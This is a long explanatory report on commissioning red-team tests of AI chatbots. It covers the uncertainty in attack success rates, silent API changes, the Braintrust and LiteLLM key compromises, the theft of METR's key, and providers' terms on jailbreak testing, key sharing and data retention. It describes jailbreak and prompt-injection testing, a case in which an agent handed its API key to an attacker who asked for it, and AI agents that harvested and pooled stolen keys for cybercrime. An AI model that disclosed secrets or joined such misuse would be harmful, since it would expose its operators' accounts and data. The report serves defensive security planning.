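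Small samples make attack success rates less certain, even without an adaptive attacker. Anthropic's safeguards stopped every attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of what users do in a browser, as many as 2.3% of such scenarios could still be vulnerable.

### What can change behind an API

Repeating a test exactly may produce a different result because models usually choose each token partly at random. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that a failed prompt could later succeed with identical wording in a contest of nearly 330,000 attempts run by the security company Pangea. If 1,000 independent attacks each have a 2% chance of success, 95% of runs will produce about 11 to 29 successes, so a drop from 25 to 15 after a fix could easily be due to chance.

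Setting the temperature to zero removes deliberate randomness but not all variation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a server handles requests in batches, and other customers' requests in the same batch can slightly alter the model's calculations. Two identical requests may also go to different processors.

The model may change without notice. Some APIs return log probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next token. Chauvin and colleagues used these to monitor 189 endpoints from ten companies for changes over more than four months in 2025. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and asked for one token. Because the values fluctuate even when nothing has changed, they compared each day's average with the next and flagged only large shifts.

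Monitoring found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host, and one affected xAI's Grok 4. None were found on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The average was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, which would give an endpoint roughly a one-in-five chance of changing between two scans three months apart. The OpenAI result is reassuring, but it covers only 6.9 endpoint-years of monitoring, so the true average for its endpoints could still be about 0.43 changes per year.

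No company confirmed a particular change. xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply to the researchers. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. A suspected change could be new software or hardware that has no effect on safety. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists other possibilities, including further training, a new system prompt and quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run.

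Most APIs don't return log probabilities, but a tester can look for changes in ordinary replies instead. *You've Changed* (2025) compares features such as word count and the proportion of long words. But two hosts can serve the same model and still produce different text. *API-TAIL* (2026) attributes such differences partly to temperature settings and default system prompts, so the model being tested may have a system prompt even if the customer didn't send one.

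Providers can change their filters without changing the model. Anthropic restored access to Claude Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 after an 18-day interruption. According to F5, the model came back with a new classifier that detects requests to find software vulnerabilities or write exploit code and sends them to Claude Opus 4.8. Cybersecurity tests run before and after the interruption would have tested different systems under the same name, and some of the later replies would have come from an older model. Sending the letter "x" every hour probably wouldn't reveal such a change, because it wouldn't trigger the filter. A tester would also need to resend a fixed set of prompts that the filter previously blocked or allowed.

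Success rates can also depend on how requests reach the model. Starting in September 2025, requests to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models through the reseller OpenRouter had to allow at least 16 output tokens, while requests sent directly to OpenAI did not. In self-published results, CL Security Labs reports that attacks on a large open-weight model never succeeded on a host's shared endpoint but succeeded 26.6% of the time on a dedicated one. It attributes the difference to the host's filters. This result is weak evidence without an independent check, but a customer can easily run the same comparison.

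Success rates could also differ by account and region. A provider might relax its filters for a vetted security company, or update its servers in Europe a week after those in the United States. If FAR.AI had special access, an ordinary customer who repeated its test might encounter different filters.

### Who benefits from a high or low rate

Companies that sell defences benefit from alarming results. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* quotes Cisco's researchers as concluding that if no model can withstand repeated attacks, "the security perimeter has to move outside the model". The researchers recommended guardrails, monitoring and red teaming, and Cisco sells products for this. They also wrote in their report's title that closed models "collapse" under repeated attacks, although attacks on three of the fifteen models succeeded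 less often in conversations than in single messages.

Providers choose which tests to publish and benefit from reassuring results, so a provider with a poor result in one area could leave that area out. VentureBeat compared four companies' documentation on prompt injection. Anthropic published results for tool use, coding, computer use and browsing. OpenAI tested only connectors, which link a model to outside services, and used known attacks. Google published no injection test for Gemini 3.x, and Meta used a public set of 97 tasks. A customer can't rank the four companies from these documents.

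The usual reply is that a published method lets others check the result, whoever paid for it. Chouldechova and colleagues found the mismatch between 392 replies and one by reading the original study's description of its experiment. Readers can also recalculate Dreadnode's 85% success rate from the numbers in its paper.

Outsiders can check only what the tester discloses. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define their success rates ambiguously and leave the calculation out of the published code. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough. Outsiders also can't check the verdicts in Cisco's May report without the models' replies, or any test that a company decided not to publish.

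Having people with different interests work on the same study can also help. The paper by Dziemian and colleagues on Gray Swan's contest has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, and government AI institutes in the United States and Britain. A developer would have trouble quietly removing its own bad results from such a paper. All the developers might still prefer an easier test, but the government researchers have less reason to want one.

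A company's commercial interest is a good reason to examine how it chose its attacks, attempt limit and target, but not to assume that its figures are false. In August 2026, Gray Swan announced a guide in its *Latest News* to "snake oil" in AI security, which warns developers about vendors that present coverage of a security framework as protection. Gray Swan competes with some of those vendors, but customers can still judge its advice on the merits.

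### What a report must state

Someone who wants to reproduce an attack success rate needs to know:

- **The target:** the provider, exact model snapshot, address, region, type of account and test dates, along with the system prompt, tools, temperature, reasoning level, output limit and any known filters.
- **The attacks:** the prompts themselves, or how the tester wrote and selected them, which models they had already worked on, and whether they adapted to replies.
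- **The attempts:** how many the tester allowed for each goal, how many messages each could contain, whether the program deleted refusals, and when it stopped.
- **The judge:** the model or rule, its version, instructions and threshold, and its error rates for each target.
- **The calculation:** the numbers above and below the line, including how the tester counted errors, blocked replies and repeated successes.

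Scale AI's *Adversarial Robustness*, a leaderboard retired in January 2025, shows how much a tester can disclose about its attacks without publishing them all. Ten full-time red-teamers wrote its 1,000 prompts, 91.5% of them without targeting a particular model. The person who made the final selection hadn't written any of the prompts or seen any model's replies. Scale AI also named the three models its red-teamers had practised on most, and acknowledged that this practice could raise or lower those models' rankings.

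A tester may have good reason to withhold prompts on dangerous subjects, but it can still share them with a few independent researchers, as FAR.AI offers to do with its full report. It should also keep every reply and the verdict on it. Providers fix jailbreaks and retire old snapshots, so a later tester may be unable to run the same attacks on the same target, but could still score the original replies with a better judge.

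## Two compromises that exposed provider keys: Braintrust and LiteLLM

Braintrust and LiteLLM handle provider keys much as red-teaming companies do, though neither sells red teaming. Braintrust runs a hosted platform where businesses evaluate and monitor their AI applications. It stored customers' keys on its own systems, as hosted scanners do. LiteLLM makes a library that lets a program call many providers' models in one format. The library runs on the customer's own machines, like garak or Promptfoo's program. In 2026, attackers broke into Braintrust and twice put malware into LiteLLM's releases.

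### Braintrust's central store

On 4 May 2026, Braintrust received a report of suspicious behaviour and found that attackers had entered one of its accounts at AWS, Amazon's cloud service. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, the account probably gave them access to the keys that customers use to call AI models. Braintrust locked the account, replaced its internal secrets and emailed customers on 5 May, advising them all to replace any organisation-level provider keys used with the platform.

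*Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the company's notice at more length. Braintrust had confirmed that the incident affected one customer, and it was still investigating suspicious spikes in AI model use reported by three others. It had found no wider exposure, but it warned the administrators of every organisation with a stored provider key.

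These numbers reflect signs of misuse, so they may understate how many keys the attackers copied. An attacker who copied every key but used only four would leave the same evidence as one who copied only those four. Jaime Blasco, chief technology officer of security company Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that the platform probably held keys for companies such as Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe. His estimate, made from outside the platform, doesn't establish that those companies' keys were stolen.

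Braintrust told customers to delete or revoke the old key, enter a new one and check its timestamp. Revoking the old key with the provider is the important step, because deleting it only from Braintrust's settings would leave the attacker's copy working.

Braintrust doesn't appear to have published the cause since then, so customers can't tell whether the attackers used a stolen password, a software flaw or something else, or whether the company has fixed the problem. The company said it would record when each provider key changes and who changed it. That would help a customer confirm it had replaced a key, but it wouldn't stop an intruder from reading the stored keys.

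### How attackers got LiteLLM's publishing token

The first attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a program that checks software for security flaws. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* dates the start to 19 March 2026, when attackers changed the version labels on Trivy's GitHub component to point to a malicious release. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy without specifying a version, so it ran the attackers' code.

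Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, name two further weaknesses. Every step of the build shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM's releases. The malicious Trivy could therefore read the PyPI token, which a security check did not need. Snyk places the theft on GitHub's build service, but Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM and are better placed to know, say that everything ran on another service, CircleCI. The weakness is the same on either service.

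With the token, the attackers could upload packages to PyPI without changing LiteLLM's source code on GitHub, so a customer who inspected that code would have found nothing wrong. They published version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

### How the two releases collected keys

The malware in version 1.82.7 was in the code for LiteLLM's proxy, a server that passes requests to providers, and ran only when a program loaded that code. Version 1.82.8 also contained a file called `litellm_init.pth`. Python reads `.pth` files whenever it starts and can run commands in them. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing this version was enough to trigger the theft. If a customer had version 1.82.8 in the same Python environment as garak, starting garak would have run the malware even if the scan never used LiteLLM.

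The malware copied environment variables, which is where garak and Promptfoo's program look for provider keys. It also searched for configuration files, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to other machines. It tried to retrieve secrets from AWS Secrets Manager too, according to the official advisory reposted in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026). Moving a provider key from a file to a cloud vault wouldn't have protected it if the infected machine had permission to open the vault.

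The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to models.litellm.cloud, an address that LiteLLM doesn't own. Only the attackers could decrypt the data, so a victim with a complete record of its network traffic could see that the malware had sent data but not which keys it included, and would have to replace all of them.

FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes a backdoor that stayed on the machine after the package was removed and, where it could, spread through clusters of connected servers. A customer that put new keys on an infected machine before cleaning it could lose those too.

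FutureSearch, which makes AI research software, found the malware because of a mistake in it. The malicious file started a new Python process, which read the same file and started another, and so on until the machine crashed. Without this mistake, the attackers might have gone unnoticed for longer.

### Which scanners were at risk

LiteLLM was on the FutureSearch machine that crashed because a plugin for Cursor, a code editor, had installed it as a dependency. FutureSearch's engineers hadn't chosen to install it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warns that agent frameworks and tools for coordinating models could also bring in the library as a dependency, but it doesn't name any red-teaming products.

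A Python scanner that connects to many providers could well use LiteLLM, directly or through another package. Even then, it would have endangered only customers who installed or updated it during the attack and received a malicious version of LiteLLM. Because exposure could differ between users of the same scanner, each customer has to check its own installations.

LiteLLM recommended the command `pip show litellm`, which lists the installed version and the packages that require LiteLLM. But pip is a Python program, so running it on a machine with version 1.82.8 would start the malware again. When LiteLLM released malware a second time, in October, it told users to delete the malicious files before running pip, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. It is safer to search the disk for `litellm_init.pth` or check old build logs for the version number.

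### Forty minutes or five and a half hours

LiteLLM says the March releases were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them, which would mean the quarantine began at about 11:19 UTC. But Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) reports that FutureSearch discovered the malware at 11:48, and FutureSearch says it was the first to report it to PyPI. Unless PyPI acted before that report, at least one of these times is wrong.

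Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* puts the exposure at about five and a half hours because it counts until PyPI deleted the files, at about 16:00. A quarantine should already stop normal installations, so this figure may be too long. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed between 10:39 and 16:00, and customers should use at least that window. A copy saved in a company's own package cache could have caused an infection even later.

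LiteLLM also published a user-written script that searches a company's GitHub build logs for the malicious versions. By default, it covers only 08:00 to 12:44 UTC. A customer that changed the date but not the hours would miss more than three hours of the period LiteLLM advises checking.

The victim counts also measure different things. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in March and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. Another company, CloudSEK, put the number of exposed organisations at close to 2,500. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 software pipelines.

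Pipelines are automated jobs that build or test software. The OECD figures work out to about 174 pipelines per organisation. One company can own several domains, so the number of domains may not match the number of organisations. None of these counts shows how many working provider keys the attackers obtained, which may be far fewer or far more than 2,500.

### The second attack on LiteLLM

After March, LiteLLM began signing its Docker images, which package the software with everything it needs to run. It also replaced its long-lived publishing credentials and restricted publishing to an account tied to one laptop in its office. But on 21 October, its release system built, signed and published another malicious version, 1.107.0.

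LiteLLM at first suspected that the attacker had taken login tokens from an internal server's logs. In its list of incident reports, LiteLLM (2026) warns that parts of this account were wrong and refers readers to an analysis from 23 October, which The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises. On 27 May, someone published a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental LiteLLM platform. The team noticed and marked the key for revocation, but nobody revoked it.

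On 10 October, 136 days later, the attacker used this key to enter the platform and steal a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account. The attacker then obtained similar tokens for two engineers. In the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its laptop rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

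The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC, and the security company Wiz reports about 49,000 downloads. Another security company, Socket, puts LiteLLM's normal downloads at about 23 million a week, or about 237,000 every 104 minutes. The malicious version therefore accounted for about a fifth of the downloads expected in that time, probably because many systems request a specific older version. The comparison is rough because downloads vary over the day and one automated system can download the same package many times.

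About four and a half hours after the malware took the data, the attacker began testing whether stolen AWS credentials gave access to models on Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models. Security researchers call the use of stolen accounts to run AI models "LLMjacking".

### What a stolen key allows

Stolen keys are valuable mainly because the owner pays for the thief's use of the models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had a key stolen in March in an unrelated incident. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that a researcher had built an app whose login check failed without warning, leaving an agent open to the internet for several days. The attacker got the agent's provider key by asking the agent for it. A red-team test of the app might well have found this weakness.

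Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, or nearly $29,000 a day. The model's developer had given METR the credits for free, so METR didn't lose that money. A customer with an ordinary paid account could have been billed for the usage.

The thief's requests also look to the provider like the customer's own. If someone used the bank's key to write malware, the provider might suspend the bank's account and cut off its chatbot. Customers that run red-team tests are less likely to notice such requests, because their own tests also ask for dangerous material.

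Someone who steals a key gets any special access attached to it, such as an unreleased model or less restrictive filters. METR's key belonged to its account for publicly available models, so it presumably didn't give access to the unreleased models that METR also tests. Keeping the accounts separate may have prevented a more serious theft.

A thief with a stolen key can read the bank's past conversations, uploaded files or logs if the provider stores them and the key has permission to read them. The chat-completion endpoint itself doesn't return earlier prompts. The bank could limit what a thief can read by keeping the conversation history on its own machine and deleting uploaded files after each test.

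An ordinary model key also wouldn't let the thief read the chatbot's database, open reports on a testing vendor's platform or watch conversations between the chatbot and its users. A key with administrative rights is more dangerous. If it can create other keys, the thief can use it to create another that still works after the customer revokes the stolen one.

These limits apply to someone who has only the key. The LiteLLM attackers also had software running on the victim's machine. The October version could download and run more code, so they could have used it to copy garak's logs, including the list of attacks that had worked.

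### Testing the safeguards against both cases

Few safeguards would have worked equally well against a breach of Braintrust's store and malware on the customer's own machine.

| Safeguard | Key stored with Braintrust | Key on a machine with malicious LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Separate project and key for each test | Keeps the live application's key out of the store | Helps only if the other keys are on different machines |
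| Narrow permissions | Protect stored data but still allow model use | Same |
| Spending cap | Limits the bill | Same |
| Expiry after the scan | Protects keys from finished tests | Works if the key expires before the thief uses it |
| Short-lived tokens | Help if Braintrust can't renew them alone | Help little while the malware can request new ones |
| Customer-run proxy | Keeps the provider key away from Braintrust | Helps if the proxy is on a separate, clean machine |
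| Pinned packages | No effect | Keep out the malicious version |
| Usage alerts | Reveal misuse after it starts | Same |

If the bank had given Braintrust a key used only for testing, it could have revoked that key on 5 May without taking its chatbot offline. It would still need to check whether the provider's terms allow it to give a key to a vendor. A separate test key helps less on an employee's laptop that also holds the chatbot's key, because the malware would take both. The bank should run the scanner on a temporary machine that holds only the test key.

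The cap should also apply to the test project alone. With one cap for everything, a thief could use up the month's budget and leave the chatbot unable to answer customers. If the bank plans an agent scan with 50 goals, each using 120,000 input tokens as in the Prisma AIRS example, the 6 million input tokens would cost $30 at $5 per million. If the replies cost another $30, a $100 cap would leave room for the scan and limit a thief to one six-thousandth of what METR's attacker used. METR had no way to cap keys that used free credits.

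A key used for a short scan, like the 17-minute Netskope example, could be set to expire after an hour. Such a key would have been useless by the time the October attacker started testing credentials. A one-hour limit would be impractical for continuous evaluation of an application, which is a common reason to store a key with a platform.

Automatic expiry also protects against exposure when a team forgets to revoke a key. LiteLLM's team knew in May that it had published its master key but failed to revoke it. A 90-day expiry would have disabled the key in August, well before the attacker used it.

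Longer tests can use short-lived tokens, like those Prisma AIRS can obtain through OAuth. A stolen token soon expires, but an attacker who controls the system that requests the tokens can keep getting new ones. In March, LiteLLM's attackers stole a long-lived publishing token and used it from outside the release process. In October, they took control of that process, which then published the malware with its own valid credentials. A hosted scanner that stores the secret for renewing its tokens is vulnerable to the same kind of takeover.

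The bank could keep the provider key on its own proxy and give the vendor a temporary key that works only there. A thief who broke into the vendor would then have to go through the proxy, where the bank could limit requests or shut off access. This would have helped in the Braintrust case.

But a proxy holds many provider keys in one place, and LiteLLM's is popular. The October malware searched the proxy's database for stored provider credentials. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes an Amazon report on attackers who used AI agents to search for LiteLLM and similar applications exposed to the internet. The agents took provider keys, checked that they worked and pooled them to pay for more searching. Amazon cautioned that the attackers hadn't necessarily breached every target in the agents' records.

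Even a private proxy can leak keys through its logs. In March, LiteLLM reported a bug that could write login headers, including API keys, to logs in plain text when a custom safety check returned the whole request. Administrators or anyone with access to the monitoring system could read the keys. The bank would need to keep such headers out of its logs, install security fixes promptly and accept connections only from the vendor's IP addresses.

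Pinning a package means installing an exact version instead of the newest one. The March attack didn't affect LiteLLM's official Docker image because the image pinned its dependencies. In October, the image itself was malicious, and so were the images labelled "latest" and "main-stable", because LiteLLM's release system moves those labels to new versions.

A customer has to pin the version of everything its scanner installs. If it pins only the scanner's version, the next installation may still bring in a malicious LiteLLM. The customer should also record a hash of each file, a short fingerprint calculated from its contents, because the attackers in the Trivy case changed what existing version labels pointed to. Checking signatures wouldn't have been enough in October, when LiteLLM's own system signed the malware.

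Pinned versions eventually need updating, and waiting briefly before installing new releases makes this safer. PyPI removed all three malicious versions of LiteLLM within hours, so a rule against installing anything less than a day old would have avoided them. Dholakia and Jaff planned a similar delay for the packages LiteLLM uses. Such a rule also delays urgent security fixes by a day unless someone makes an exception.

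METR missed the theft for weeks because its researchers routinely send huge numbers of requests. A usage alert based on its normal traffic would have needed a very high threshold. ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys* adds that METR's dashboard at the time didn't show rate-limited requests to everyone.

A key used for a single test is much easier to monitor. It should receive no requests before or after the scan, so any request at those times is suspicious. During the scan, the customer can compare the provider's request count with the scanner's log. If garak recorded 3,000 requests and the provider counted 4,500, the customer would need to explain the other 1,500. Some might be retries, but a thief could also have sent them.

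### Checking the provider's controls

The customer depends on the provider for most of these safeguards, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't necessarily offer the same controls for every kind of account. A control's name can also be misleading, since a "budget" might stop requests or only send an email.

The bank can test the controls before it gives a key to anyone. It could set a very low cap and send cheap requests until it passes the limit, allowing for any delay in billing. It could also use the test key to try to list stored files, create a second key, and call the model after the key expires. These attempts should all fail, as should any request past the cap. If one succeeds, the bank needs another safeguard, such as its own proxy or a reminder to revoke the key by hand.

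OpenAI's audit log records when someone creates, changes or deletes an API key or a service account (an identity meant for software), so it could reveal a spare key made by a thief. However, OpenAI (2026) reported in an incident review that it had lost some of these entries and that its first attempt in February to restore them only partly succeeded. A customer should therefore also keep its own list of keys and regularly compare it with the active keys on its account.

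## What providers allow: permission, key sharing and retention

A bank that hires a red-teaming service to attack its own chatbot may also need permission from the model's provider. The bank can authorise attacks on its application, but those attacks also reach the provider's model, and the bank can't waive the provider's rules on jailbreaks, keys and suspensions.

### Permission from the owner and from the provider

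The owner's permission covers the application, including its servers, documents, tools and user accounts. Breaking into someone else's computer system is a crime in many countries, so a service normally wants written authorisation that lists the systems, dates and methods. Similarly, customers of OpenAI's managed red-teaming service need OpenAI's express written permission even to use it to look for flaws in open-source code.

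The provider's permission covers what people do with the model. FAR.AI and Cisco attacked models directly, so they had no application owner to ask. By contrast, the flaw in NVISO's demonstration chatbot was a missing permission check, which a tester could look for without trying to defeat the provider's safeguards. Most commercial scans include both kinds of attack, so they need permission from both the provider and the application owner.

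If a third company supplies the attacking model, its rules may also apply. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bans customers from using Claude to "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services". If a service used Claude to write jailbreaks for an OpenAI model without OpenAI's approval, it could break both companies' rules.

Resellers add their own rules. OpenRouter requires prior approval for any red teaming because, it says, most providers' terms don't support it. Applicants must list the models, the kinds of attack and the expected timeline. Approval generally takes five business days, and OpenRouter can refuse. Customers who test without approval risk losing access to a model, a provider or the whole platform.

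### The rules of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

OpenAI spreads its rules over several documents. Its main contract for businesses is the Services Agreement, but its *Service terms* take priority where the two conflict. The answers below use the May 2025 edition of the agreement. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms, lists a newer edition dated 1 January 2026, so customers should check their own contract.

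Anthropic's rules are mainly in its Usage Policy and *Commercial Terms of Service*. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* supplement its general API terms, and Google Cloud customers have a separate contract.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the text | Services Agreement, May 2025; Service terms, 13 November 2026; data page undated | Usage Policy, 12 November 2026; Commercial Terms, 17 June 2025; retention page undated | Older edition of the Gemini API terms; general API terms, 2021; Google Cloud page, 2 September 2025 |
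| May a customer attempt jailbreaks? | OpenAI recommends red-teaming your own application but bans bypassing its safety measures, with no stated exception for tests | Only with prior authorisation | Not if they try to bypass safety features, though Google may make exceptions |
| May it give its key to a contractor? | No transfer of keys to third parties | No specific rule, but the customer answers for all activity under its account | Customers must keep keys confidential |
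| How long does the provider keep prompts and replies? | Up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm | Up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | On Google Cloud, classifiers check for abuse and Google may log suspicious prompts |
| What can happen to the account? | Limits or suspension, sometimes without notice | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination | Suspension, sometimes without notice |

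The dates of Anthropic's two contracts come from ConductAtlas and ConductAtlas' *Provision record*.

OpenAI's position on jailbreaks is the least clear. In *Safety best practices*, OpenAI advises developers to red-team their applications and check, for example, whether prompt injection can redirect a feature. The Service terms require customers to use the API in accordance with OpenAI's documentation, which includes this advice. A customer therefore has a good argument that OpenAI permits this kind of testing.

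The argument is weaker for attacks on the model's own safeguards. OpenAI bans customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and the advice to red-team an application doesn't clearly override that ban. OpenAI warns in its *Usage policies* (2025) that people who circumvent its safeguards may lose access, and *Our commitment to community safety* lists attempts to circumvent safeguards among the uses the company may prohibit. A tester is probably allowed to try to make a shop's chatbot recommend a competitor, but might not be allowed to try to get bomb-making instructions from it, even if the shop wants to know whether that would work.

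Anthropic states more clearly that customers need prior authorisation to bypass its guardrails through methods such as jailbreaking and prompt injection. Its policy has an exception for security research on systems that the tester owns or has permission to test, but this applies only to the section on breaking into computers and networks. The jailbreaking rule is in another section, so a bank that read only the exception could easily think its own consent was enough.

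Google tells Gemini API customers not to try to bypass its protective measures. Its separate Prohibited Use Policy allows for exceptions on educational, documentary, scientific or artistic grounds, or where the public benefit outweighs the harm, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. The exceptions are at Google's discretion, so a researcher can't assume that a scientific purpose is enough.

### Can a contractor hold the key?

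Under OpenAI's agreement, customers may not "buy, sell, or transfer API keys from, to, or with a third party". Hosted scanners such as Prisma AIRS and Netskope have a form for customers to enter an OpenAI key. Read literally, the clause seems to prohibit customers from doing so.

The clause could be read more narrowly. "Transfer" comes straight after "buy" and "sell", so OpenAI may have meant only to stop people trading in keys. A contractor that uses the key only for the bank's test isn't trading in it, and the bank can revoke the key at any time. But OpenAI's agreement expressly allows customers to share confidential information with contractors who need it and accept a duty of confidentiality, and the clause on keys has no such exception. A customer should ask OpenAI before using a hosted scanner, or choose an arrangement in which the key stays on the customer's own machines.

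Anthropic's Commercial Terms have no equivalent clause, so a customer may be able to lend a key to a contractor. The customer is responsible for whatever the contractor does with it. Anthropic also forbids customers from giving access to anyone it has banned. A customer could unknowingly break this rule by lending a key to a red-teaming service whose own account Anthropic had closed over earlier tests.

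A proxy lets the bank run the test without sharing its provider key. Anthropic bans reselling or proxying Claude "through unauthorized means", such as services that route requests through consumer subscriptions or misrepresent which product is making them. A bank's proxy for its own test does neither, so the ban probably doesn't apply, but the bank could mention the proxy when it asks for permission to test.

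### A bank's account is flagged

Suppose the bank authorises a service to attack its Claude chatbot over a weekend. The service sends 3,000 messages through the chatbot's ordinary web page, and the bank's server passes them to Anthropic using the bank's API key. Some messages ask for other customers' balances, and others use role play to seek instructions for fraud. Anthropic's classifiers flag 400 of them. On Monday, Anthropic suspends the account and the chatbot stops working.

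The service hasn't wronged the bank if it stayed within the agreed dates and methods. But the bank has probably broken its contract with Anthropic if it didn't get prior authorisation. The fraud requests were jailbreak attempts, and the customer is responsible for all activity under its account, including messages written by a contractor.

It is less clear whether Anthropic's rule covers the requests for balances. They were attempts to override the bank's instructions, and none of Anthropic's safeguards is meant to keep the £8,000 transfer limit secret. But the rule names prompt injection without distinguishing between injections that defeat Anthropic's safeguards and those that defeat a customer's instructions. On a strict reading, the bank would need approval even to test whether its chatbot discloses confidential information.

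The service's own position is also uncertain. Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use them through another company's application. That would include the service, but contract law determines whether the policy binds a company that never agreed to it. If the service has its own Anthropic account, perhaps to run a judging model, Anthropic could act against that account too.

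Anthropic may suspend the bank under the Commercial Terms if it reasonably believes there has been a breach, even without proof. It promises to make reasonable efforts to notify the customer in writing and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem, but it accepts no liability for losses in the meantime. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a blocked reply alone isn't evidence of a violation, so the bank could argue that some of the 400 flags were for legitimate questions about fraud.

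If the chatbot ran on an OpenAI model, the bank could also cite OpenAI's advice to red-team applications. OpenAI could still suspend the account for violating the agreement, without prior notice if reasonably necessary. Breaching the rules on keys or safety measures would also remove the bank's usual protection from claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits. If the bank had paid OpenAI $60,000 in the previous twelve months, that sum would normally cap its liability to OpenAI. The cap doesn't apply to gross negligence, wilful misconduct or the bank's duty to cover certain claims by third parties.

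A lawsuit over an honest test seems unlikely. Losing the chatbot for several days is a more realistic risk, and the bank can reduce it by writing to the provider before the scan. The message should state the model, the dates, the expected number of requests, the kinds of attack and the company running the test, and the bank should wait for a reply before starting. A separate account for the test might protect the live chatbot, but only if the provider knows about both accounts. Anthropic bans using multiple accounts to avoid detection.

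OpenAI lets customers attach a "safety identifier", normally a scrambled username, to each request to distinguish users. The bank could give the red-teaming service its own identifier so that OpenAI could trace the attacks to one source. OpenAI recommends these identifiers partly because they reduce the chance that one person's misuse will disrupt access for a whole organisation, but using one doesn't give the service permission to run attacks.

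If the provider suspends the account, the bank may be able to appeal. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for January to June 2026. About 11% of appeals therefore succeeded, if the company decided them all in that period. The totals don't separate testers from other users, so they are a poor guide to the bank's chances.

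### What the provider keeps after a test

A test deliberately produces the kind of material that providers keep longest. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives a standard limit of 30 days for API inputs and outputs. If a classifier flags a chat as a violation, Anthropic can keep the chat for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. In the bank's test, Anthropic might delete the 2,600 unflagged exchanges within 30 days and keep the 400 flagged ones for two years after the scan.

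Those 400 exchanges could reveal the bank's internal rules, including the £8,000 limit, as well as the attacks. Each request normally includes the system prompt and any earlier turns, so keeping a single flagged request is enough to preserve those rules.

OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain prompts, replies and classifier output, for up to 30 days. It may keep them longer when the law requires it, or when reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people. It gives no separate maximum for flagged content, so a customer can't assume that OpenAI will delete the record of a successful attack sooner than Anthropic would.

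What OpenAI retains also depends on the endpoint. Its chat-completion endpoint normally stores text only in abuse logs, while its newer Responses endpoint also stores replies for at least 30 days by default. Stored conversations remain until the customer deletes them.

OpenAI customers can apply for Zero Data Retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs. OpenAI has to approve the request, and after notifying the customer in writing, it can withdraw the option for particular models if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep flagged content and have staff read it. Red-team traffic is more likely than ordinary traffic to lead to this.

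Classifiers can still check prompts under zero retention. OpenRouter explains that some classifiers examine a prompt during processing, so they can flag it even if no one stores it. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, classifiers also make the first check on Google Cloud, and Google may then log prompts that look suspicious.

Reporting a bad reply can also extend retention. If a tester uses Anthropic's feedback button, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years. The red-teaming service keeps its own copies under its own rules, so deleting the provider's copy doesn't remove the service's.

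### When a reply contains personal data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) divides responsibility between controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle the data on a controller's behalf and follow its instructions. Britain's version of the law keeps the same roles.

If the bank's chatbot reveals a real customer's balance during a test, the bank is the controller of that data because it collected the data and decided to run the test. The red-teaming service is a processor as long as it uses the reply only to carry out the bank's instructions. The two need a contract that covers, among other things, security, confidentiality and what happens to the data afterwards. If the service sends replies to another company's model for judging, that company becomes a further processor, and the service needs the bank's authorisation to use it.

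These roles depend on what a company actually does with the data. If the service adds the chatbot's replies to a library that it uses to improve its attacks on other customers' chatbots, it is using the data for its own purpose. That makes it a controller for that use, and it needs its own legal basis, even if it is called a "processor" in the contract.

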